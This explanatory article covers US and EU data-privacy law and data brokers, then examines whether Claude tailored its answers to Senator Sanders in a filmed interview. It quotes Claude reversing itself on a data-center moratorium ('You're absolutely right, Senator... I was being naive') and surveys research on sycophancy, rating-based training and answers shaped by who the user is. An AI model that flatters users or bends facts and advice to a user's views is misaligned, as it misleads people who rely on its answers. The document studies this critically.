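State laws differ widely in which businesses they cover. Louisiana's covers businesses that have annual revenue above $25 million, handle the data of at least 75,000 people, households or devices, or earn half their revenue from selling data. Delaware will start covering companies that handle the data of 10,000 people, down from 35,000, according to *State Privacy Patchwork Expands Again*, from the law firm Wiley. Delaware residents will also be able to ask which specific outside companies received their data, with some exceptions. That could help Dana trace data from the weather app to the broker.

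The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group whose members include Google and Meta, complains that differences between state laws raise costs and create uncertainty. Its members have an interest in weaker rules, but a small company selling in 50 states does have a harder job than it would under a single law. The differences also make it harder for people to know their rights.

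### How California's deletion request works

Deletion rights were of little use against data brokers when people had to write to each one. Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *Deletion Obligations Under DROP Are Here* notes that people rarely know which brokers have their information. California passed the Delete Act in 2023 to solve this problem. The California Privacy Protection Agency (CalPrivacy) built the Delete Request and Opt-out Platform (DROP), which opened to residents in January 2026.

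A resident fills in one form with details such as a name and email address. DROP hashes the details, much as companies do when they match customer lists. Since 1 August, registered brokers have had to download the requests at least every 45 days and delete any matching data, as CalPrivacy's *DROP Data Broker Deletions, How Do They Work?* (2026) explains. If a broker gets new data on the person later, it has to delete that too and may not sell it in the meantime.

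If Dana lived in California and entered only her email address in DROP, a broker that knew her only by her phone's advertising identifier would find no match, but she could add that identifier to her request. Her supermarket could still keep its receipts because DROP doesn't cover data that a business collected directly from its customers.

*California privacy agency director Kemp to leave after two-year tenure* (Smalley, 2026) reported that more than 600,000 people had used DROP by late November, with an average of over 200 deletions each. That is a fast start, but it is only about 1.5% of Californians. *The Fine Print* (Tobin, 2026), an article on a privacy company's blog, pointed out that brokers report the deletions themselves, and that they can keep exempt data and delay deleting backup copies. Tobin suggested that CalPrivacy publish how often brokers answer "record deleted", "opted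 out of sale", "exempted" or "not found", so that people could see what happened to requests that did not end in deletion.

At its August board meeting, CalPrivacy said that only about 30% of registered brokers had started processing requests, according to Safar's *California DROP Is Now Enforceable. Are Data Brokers Ready?* The other 70% were not necessarily breaking the law, because brokers had 45 days from the start of August to collect their first requests.

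A broker that ignores a deletion request owes $200 per person per day, according to Manatt's *California’s First-of-Its-Kind Data Deletion Platform Goes Live*. About 450,000 people had signed up by August, so a broker that processed none of their requests could owe $90 million for one day. Actual fines have been much smaller. Around the start of September, a Virginia broker agreed to pay $36,400 for registering late (Law360's *Calif. Privacy Agency Keeps Regulatory Heat On Data Brokers*). Independent audits, which could show whether brokers delete what they say they do, don't start until 2028, five years after the act passed.

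California has also strengthened the right to delete data held by ordinary businesses. At present a shop can refuse to delete information it bought from someone else. From January 2027 it will have to delete that as well, under a law described in CalPrivacy's *California Expands Privacy Protections by Strengthening Deletion Rights* (2026). Delaware, Indiana, Maryland and New Jersey already required this. But no other state has a single deletion request for all registered brokers, and only four states have laws specifically on data brokers, according to Mondaq's *Is Your Business a Data Broker?*

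### The federal rules on data brokers

In December 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed much tighter federal limits on data brokers. The rule would have treated brokers that sell information such as income and credit history like credit bureaus. They would have had to keep the data reasonably accurate, let people dispute mistakes, and sell it only for certain purposes, which don't include most marketing. In May 2025, under the Trump administration, the bureau withdrew the proposal and said such a rule was no longer necessary or appropriate.

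Since June 2024, an act of Congress has barred data brokers from selling Americans' sensitive data to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, or to companies those countries control. The data covered include precise locations and records of someone's browsing across websites. A Justice Department rule that took effect in April 2025 restricts a wider range of deals involving large amounts of sensitive data. For precise location, the rule applies to data on more than 1,000 devices.

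These rules protect national security more than privacy. A broker that can't sell Dana's movements to a Chinese company can still sell them to an American one, subject to state law and any FTC order against that broker.

### How European law differs

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since May 2018, requires a company to have a legal reason before it uses anyone's data. Consent is one of six such reasons, and it must be specific, informed, freely given, and as easy to withdraw as to give. A company generally can't reuse data for a purpose incompatible with the original one. If Dana agreed to share her location to get a weather forecast, that would not cover selling records of her movements.

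Enforcement has been slow. On the day the GDPR took effect, the privacy group noyb complained that Facebook and Instagram made people accept personalized ads as part of their terms of service. More than four years later, in January 2023, the Irish regulator, which oversees Meta in Europe, fined the company €390 million over the practice.

The law has reduced tracking without ending it. Guy Aridor, Yeon-Koo Che and Tobias Salz found that a company collecting data from online travel sites could observe about 12.5% fewer consumers after the GDPR took effect. But in 2024 the news site netzpolitik.org and the broadcaster Bayerischer Rundfunk obtained about 3.6 billion location records from phones in Germany, which an American broker had given out as a free sample.

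Europe has gone furthest in restricting the kind of political targeting Claude described. Since October 2025, campaigns in the EU have been allowed to target online ads using personal data only if they collected the data directly from the person, with explicit and separate consent. They may not profile people using sensitive data, such as ethnicity, religion or political opinions. Each ad must show who paid for it and whether it was targeted.

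Google and Meta stopped selling political ads in the EU rather than comply with its rules on them, which Meta called "unworkable". Their withdrawal ended microtargeted political ads on the biggest platforms, but it also took away a cheap way for small parties and charities to reach people. The rules don't stop platforms from favoring divisive posts that nobody paid to promote.

### The remedies Claude proposed

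Before Sanders persuaded it to support a moratorium on data centers, Claude recommended strict rules on data. Techdirt quotes it as proposing explicit consent, limits on training data, and rights to access and delete information. It also mentioned transparency requirements. All of these already exist somewhere:

| Remedy | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit consent | Sensitive data, in many states with general laws | Sensitive data, with some exceptions |
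| Limits on training data | No general federal limit | GDPR rules on personal data |
| Access and deletion | General laws in 23 states, some not yet in effect | Right for everyone, with exceptions |
| Transparency | Privacy policies; training-data summaries in California | Privacy notices; training-data summaries; labels on political ads |

Critics of consent mainly object that it leaves too much of the work to individuals. At the June hearing, Caitriona Fitzgerald of the Electronic Privacy Information Center said that limits on data only help if they reduce what companies can collect and how they can use it. She objected that the SECURE Data Act would let companies collect whatever they liked if they disclosed it in a policy. In *Congress's New Privacy Bill Is Built on Empty Promises*, Null (2026) also called the bill a major step back from earlier proposals. Maryland already limits companies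 to data they reasonably need for the product a customer asked for, and bans the sale of sensitive data. Rules like those would give Dana some protection even if she clicked "agree" to everything.

In 2024, Congress considered an opt-in rule for training data. The *AI CONSENT Act One Pager* (2024), from Vermont's other senator, Peter Welch, describes a bill that would have required companies to get people's express, informed consent before training AI on their personal data. The bill didn't pass, and the big AI developers still train on consumers' chats by default. Stanford HAI reported that its researchers wanted developers to ask permission first. Few people change default settings, so asking first would probably leave developers with much less data.

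In Europe, people can object to companies training AI on their data, but companies don't always have to ask them first. In May 2025, a German court refused to stop Meta from training AI on adults' public Facebook and Instagram posts, partly because users could opt out.

Access rights often work poorly in practice. In 2025, Elina van Kempen and colleagues at the University of California, Irvine, asked 543 registered data brokers what information they held on a person. More than 40% never replied. Some that did reply asked for more personal details to verify the requester's identity, so exercising a privacy right meant giving the broker new information.

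Transparency is the easiest remedy to pass into law, but it may be the least useful to ordinary people. In Pew's survey, 61% thought privacy policies did a poor job of explaining how companies use data. Since January 2026, California has required AI developers to publish a summary of their training data, including whether it contains personal information. Dana couldn't learn from such a summary whether a model had been trained on her own posts, though reporters and regulators might find it useful. CalPrivacy is looking for better ways to inform people. In November its board held a session on privacy notices and discussed how to make privacy rights easier to use, according to the California Privacy Protection Agency's *Meeting Notice & Agenda* (2026).

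### What Sanders has said since

Sanders has kept raising privacy concerns but doesn't seem to have proposed a privacy law of his own. Sanders (2026) listed "total invasion of privacy" among seven dangers in *What We Need to Ask Ourselves About AI*, an April article in The Nation. He asked whether privacy would become obsolete if the owners of AI could track every phone call, email, text, search, payment and movement, and whether this would lead to authoritarianism. He did not repeat Claude's proposals for consent and deletion rights.

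At the National Press Club in June, Sanders complained that there had "not been one significant piece of legislation passed" on AI, in remarks broadcast in NPR's *Sen. Bernie Sanders wants to give Americans more control over AI*. This is a stronger claim than Claude's about the speed of regulation. It reasonably describes Congress, but several states had passed AI laws by then, and many state privacy laws cover automated profiling.

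International Business Times reported that Sanders talked about phone calls again in his November interview on the podcast The Diary of a CEO, asking whether he was "being fanciful" about the loss of privacy. Phone calls go well beyond the data Claude listed in March. A company that recorded ordinary phone calls without the consent of anyone on the line would generally break federal wiretapping law.

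## Did Claude fit its answers to Sanders?

Claude probably fitted its answers to Sanders, though more in tone, emphasis and advice than in facts. The clearest sign is that it reversed its advice on data centers after he objected. Claude gave much the same account of data collection when someone else asked the same questions, but its emphasis changed when people changed the name given or the slant of the questions.

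Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they seem to want to hear. Techdirt made this its main criticism of the video in March, and The Nation (2026) reported in July that the video had set off "red flags" among experts on generative AI. A model can behave this way because of how developers train it, even without any wish to flatter.

### How training on ratings rewards agreement

After a language model has learned to predict text, developers usually train it further on people's judgments. A rater reads two answers to the same question and picks the better one. Developers use many thousands of these choices to train a second program, called a reward model, to score any answer by how much raters would probably like it. They then have the language model write answers and adjust it to make high-scoring ones more likely.

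Raters mostly pick better answers, but they also tend to prefer answers that agree with them. Suppose they choose the agreeable answer 55% of the time when two answers are otherwise equally good. The reward model learns to score agreement slightly higher. Developers then repeatedly train the language model to get higher scores, so it can end up agreeing far more than 55% of the time unless something else in the training counteracts this.

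In 2023 Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic examined real choices that raters had made between answers, and found that matching the user's views was one of the best predictors of which answer they preferred. They also tested how chatbots responded when a user doubted a correct answer and asked "Are you sure?" Claude 1.3, an early version, wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of the questions. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update within days because it flattered people, and said that giving weight to users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed.

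Ratings are only part of the cause. In 2022, Ethan Perez and colleagues, also at Anthropic, found that their largest models answered more than 90% of questions about philosophy and AI research the way the user would prefer. Models that had not yet been trained on ratings did this too, probably because people in ordinary text often talk to others who share their views.

### Three cues in the video

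Sanders began by giving his name and office. Claude's training text must include a lot about his decades of attacks on corporate greed, so his name alone was a strong clue to the answers he would like. Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of clue on 13 models, none of them Claude, in *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*. They described the user as a certain type of voter, without stating any opinion, and asked for comments on a neutral news item. Every model's comments moved towards the politics it associated with that type of voter.

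Several of Sanders's questions also implied part of their answer. He asked "what would surprise the American people" about how AI collects their information, which implies that something would. Claude accepted this and went further, replying that it "would probably shock most Americans". Sanders also asked how anyone could trust companies that profit from personal data, which made "you can't" the easy reply.

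Assumptions like these can change a model's answers a lot. *Framing the Narrative* (Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on political questions with opposite assumptions built in. For example, one question about immigration mentioned pressure on public services, and another mentioned economic growth. Answers to opposing versions were 1.14 points apart on a five-point scale. Loaded vocabulary, such as "illegal immigrants" instead of "undocumented migrants", made a difference of 0.74 points.

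The third cue was pushback. About seven and a half minutes into the video, according to the automatic transcript in PolitiQuote's *It ain't going to happen soon*, Sanders rejected one of Claude's answers and asked again.

### The data center exchange

Sanders had asked whether there should be a moratorium on new AI data centers, the huge computer facilities that run models like Claude. He already supported one. In a statement his Senate office published on 23 February, *Yes. We Need a Moratorium On Data Center Construction*, he recalled having proposed a moratorium a few months earlier. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that he was due to introduce a bill six days after posting the video, which would block new data centers until Congress regulates AI.

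Claude called the moratorium "a really tough question" with "real tradeoffs". It said a moratorium would give time to put privacy protections, transparency rules and accountability in place, but it thought a "more targeted approach might be stronger". Congress, it suggested, could impose strict rules on data straight away, such as a consent requirement, while companies kept developing AI.

Sanders replied that AI companies were "pouring hundreds of millions of dollars into the political process" to stop those safeguards. He said Claude might be right that they were the better approach, but "it ain't going to happen." He asked whether a moratorium made sense given that.

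"You're absolutely right, Senator," Claude answered. "I was being naive about the political reality." It now said waiting for the right safeguards wasn't realistic and would only give companies time to entrench their power and collect more data. It called a moratorium "a pragmatic response to that problem", saying a pause would give lawmakers like Sanders leverage to demand protections.

### Pressure or a new argument?

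Techdirt argued that Claude "immediately folded" because a person told it that it was wrong. A more charitable reading is that Claude responded to the reason Sanders gave, which had some truth in it. International Business Times UK noted that the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had announced $100 million for a political committee opposed to strict AI regulation, and that Meta had set aside tens of millions for another. Sanders also changed his question from whether a moratorium was a good idea to whether it was a good idea if the better option could never pass. Someone could sensibly answer no to the first question and yes to the second.

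Even so, Claude accepted the argument much too readily. It didn't mention that if the companies can buy enough influence to stop a consent rule, they can presumably stop a moratorium, which would cost them more, or that they could go on collecting personal data with the data centers they already have. A moratorium may be easier to pass for other reasons, since New York has passed one and opposition to data centers crosses party lines, as Sanders told the interviewer in WNYC's *Bernie Sanders Takes on Data Centers*. But he didn't make that argument to Claude, and Claude didn't ask him for one. Claude's change of direction was therefore defensible, but its words "absolutely right" overstated the case.

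*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) distinguishes a model that drops a correct answer because the user doubts it from one that corrects a wrong answer after seeing evidence. This distinction works for questions with a known answer, but it is harder to apply to Sanders's reply, which combined doubt with a reason and concerned a policy question whose right answer nobody can look up.

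*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) argues that the two behaviors largely come from the same process. The researchers took questions that a model had answered correctly and added a claim supporting a wrong answer. The models often adopted the wrong answer when the claim came from the user, and did so even more often when it came from an expert or a lookup tool. Telling the models that only an independent grader, not the user, would see the answer made little difference. On this account, a model like Claude treats whatever the user asserts as evidence and gives it too much weight, and whether the answer will please the user matters less.

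The size of the effect varies widely between models, even from one company. In a test that mixed helpful and misleading suggestions, Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time and Sonnet 5 did so 78% of the time. But Opus 5 also followed a source described as trustworthy only 27% of the time, compared with 98% for Sonnet 5. A Claude that never gave way to Sanders might also have ignored a good argument. Both models are newer than the one in the video, and nobody has confirmed which model that was, so these figures can't show how easily it would have changed its answers.

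A useful test would be to give Claude an equally good argument against a moratorium, such as a senator's warning that it could never pass. *Echoes of Agreement* (2025) found that models generally agreed more with a claim when given arguments for it and less when given arguments against it. If Claude changed its position just as readily in either direction, its support for a moratorium would mostly reflect the latest argument it had been given.

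### What happened when other people asked

The day after the video appeared, Will Manidis posted answers that Claude had given to users calling themselves Sanders and Donald Trump. By his account, Claude told "Sanders" that it collected data on a huge scale, and told "Trump" that its own collection was mostly harmless and the real problem was Clearview, a facial recognition company. Gizmodo inferred that Claude had probably tailored its answers in the video too.

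The two answers differ in tone and on whether companies collect data on a huge scale. But Claude's answers vary from one attempt to the next, and Manidis's post, as Gizmodo reproduced it, doesn't include the number of attempts. It also doesn't include an answer to someone who gave no name, so the comparison can't show whether Claude exaggerated for "Sanders", played things down for "Trump", or did some of both.

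A blogger ran a more careful test by sending Sanders's questions, word for word, to Claude with no hidden instructions. Claude again described widespread data collection for profit and a threat to democracy. It also changed its position on the moratorium in response to the objection about lobbying. Unlike the Claude in the video, it said it couldn't verify that it was talking to Sanders.

The blogger then gave Claude the transcript of the video up to that objection and had it write the next reply, three times with Sonnet 4 and three times with Opus 4. All six replies ended up supporting a moratorium, and none used the word "naive". The blog post about these tests, which Claude drafted and the blogger reviewed, treats the missing word as a sign that the video's dramatic phrasing wasn't natural. Six replies are too few to show this. If Claude called itself naive in a quarter of such conversations,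 there would still be an 18% chance that none of six replies used the word. The video may also have used a different model, and Claude's voice mode may have its own instructions.

These replays make it less likely that Sanders's staff needed secret instructions to get the answers they wanted. But the replays kept his name, his questions and his objection, so they don't show that Claude would have said the same to anyone.

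Masnick changed the slant instead, telling Claude beforehand that he was writing an article and wanted to show how silly such interviews were. This time Claude called it "a pretty significant conflation" to apply Sanders's description of data collection to Anthropic. It said microtargeting was a legitimate concern but older than AI, and added that Sanders's own campaigns had relied on sophisticated data operations. Its answer on trust changed from "You really can't" to saying that companies should earn it and others should verify it.

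Most of this is a change of emphasis. Claude told both men that political microtargeting is real. But it contradicted itself on whether AI companies' business depends on personal data, and for Anthropic the answer it gave Masnick is closer to the truth. Claude also didn't correct Masnick when he said that Sanders had told Claude it was "being naive", although Claude had used that word about itself. Masnick called his own interview as worthless as Sanders's.

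### Do models change facts or only emphasis?

Studies with thousands of questions can avoid the problems of one-off tests. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, put 500 survey questions on which Democrats and Republicans disagree to six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5. They added at most one sentence about who was asking:

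| Who was asking | Questions answered more like Democrats than Republicans |
|---|---|
| No description | 70–77% |
| "A progressive Democrat" | 85–93% |
| "A conservative Republican" | 14–43% |

Across the six models, conservatives got very different answers from those an unidentified user would get, while progressives got roughly the same ones. This is partly because the answers to unidentified users already leaned left and had little room to move further. When Törnberg and Schimmel asked the models which answer an unidentified person wanted to hear, the models picked the Democratic one 75% of the time. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) likewise found that ChatGPT's answers to users it knew nothing about were closest to those it gave left-leaning users.

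If Claude behaved the same way in March, Sanders's name may have changed its answers less than his critics assumed. The reassuring answer to "Trump" could be the unusual one in Manidis's comparison. But most of the survey questions asked for opinions, and the models had to answer with a single letter, which isn't much like describing how data brokers work.

Newer models still adapt to the user, though some do so less. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues found that Claude Haiku 5.5's answers to liberal and conservative users were 0.61 points apart on a five-point scale, compared with 1.48 for the most changeable model. Swapping loaded terms almost never made Haiku 5.5 switch sides on multiple-choice questions. Haiku 5.5 is a small model, so larger Claude models may behave differently.

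A model can also mislead by leaving things out. In the study by Fu and colleagues, a panel of three models, two of them among the 13 being tested, checked each response for missing facts or arguments from one side. The panel found such omissions in 9% of responses when the user revealed nothing, 20% when the user's political type was known, 28% when the user stated an opinion, and 39% with both. Human checkers agreed only moderately with the panel on how far responses leaned, so the increase matters more than the exact percentages. Claude's answers to Sanders, as quoted, fit this pattern because they hardly mention that profiles are often wrong or that some tracking catches fraud.

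There is some evidence that models also change their factual answers depending on the user. In *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025) placed real people's earlier chats before yes-or-no questions whose answers shouldn't depend on who asks. On politically charged topics, older people were more likely to get answers that suited a conservative worldview, and younger people answers that suited a liberal one. They tested only Llama 3 and Qwen3, and measured shifts in the probability of "yes", which can be real but too small for a user to notice.

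Language models tend to become more sycophantic the longer they interact with a person. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) used two weeks of chats from 38 people. Giving Claude Sonnet 4 a summary of what a person had discussed increased overly agreeable personal advice by 33%. Its explanations of politics moved towards a person's views only when it could infer those views, which Claude could easily do with Sanders.

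### Anthropic's tests of even-handedness

Anthropic trains Claude to treat political views fairly. *Measuring political bias in Claude* (Anthropic, 2025) lists traits the company rewards in training, including avoiding "strong partisan stances" on complex issues where reasonable people disagree. Anthropic had a commercial reason to want a good result. When it published the paper, the Trump administration was campaigning against "woke AI" and David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, was accusing the company of pushing liberal ideology, as Roytburg (2025) pointed out in *Anthropic says its latest model scores a 94% political 'even-handedness' rating*.

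The test used 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. One request might ask for help defending Democrats' health policies, and the other for help defending Republicans'. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged whether both answers showed the same depth, engagement and quality of evidence. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 95% and Sonnet 4.5 itself scored 94%, close to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro (97%) and xAI's Grok 4 (96%), and ahead of GPT-5 (89%) and Llama 4 (66%).

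GPT-5 agreed with Claude's verdicts 92% of the time, which makes it less suspicious that Claude was grading Claude. When they disagreed, Claude was sometimes stricter. According to Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude Appendix*, GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs of answers in which one was polite but never did what the user had asked.

The bigger problem with using the test to judge the Sanders video is that it measures whether a model is equally helpful to both sides, not whether it agrees with whoever is asking. A model that told everyone they were right could score very well. Each test was also a single request and a single answer, so no user ever pushed back. A model could therefore score 94% and still do everything Claude did in the data center exchange.

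Anthropic still includes political even-handedness in the safety reports it publishes with new models. It described Claude Mythos 5.1's results on its standard safety tests, which also cover bias, as "mixed" compared with the previous version, but the weakness it singled out was in refusing harmful requests.

### What a tailored answer is worth

When Schneier called Claude "pretty good on the issues", one commenter pointed out that the chatbot knew it was talking to Sanders, and asked what it would have said to someone equally prominent on the right. Claude's answers could be good on the issues and still be tailored to Sanders. Gizmodo, which also thought they were tailored, still credited Sanders with confirming what many people already know about data collection. The New Republic saw the video as a way to dramatize the technology by having it explain itself, which doesn't depend on Claude's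 answers being reliable.

Testimony is useful when a witness is much more likely to make a claim if it is true than if it is false. Agreement from a sycophantic model is weak evidence because the model might have agreed even if the claim were false. To illustrate with invented percentages, suppose a viewer is 60% sure that companies do something Claude described. If Claude would tell Sanders so 95% of the time when it was true and 80% of the time when it was false, hearing it should raise the viewer's confidence only to 64%. If the 80% were instead 20%, confidence should rise to 88%.

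By the same reasoning, Claude's most informative answer may have been its first one about data centers, in which it preferred targeted rules to the moratorium Sanders wanted. Viewers can learn much less from its later support for a moratorium.

In both calculations, the claim is at least as likely after Claude's answers as it was before. Tailoring makes the answers weaker evidence, but it doesn't make them false.
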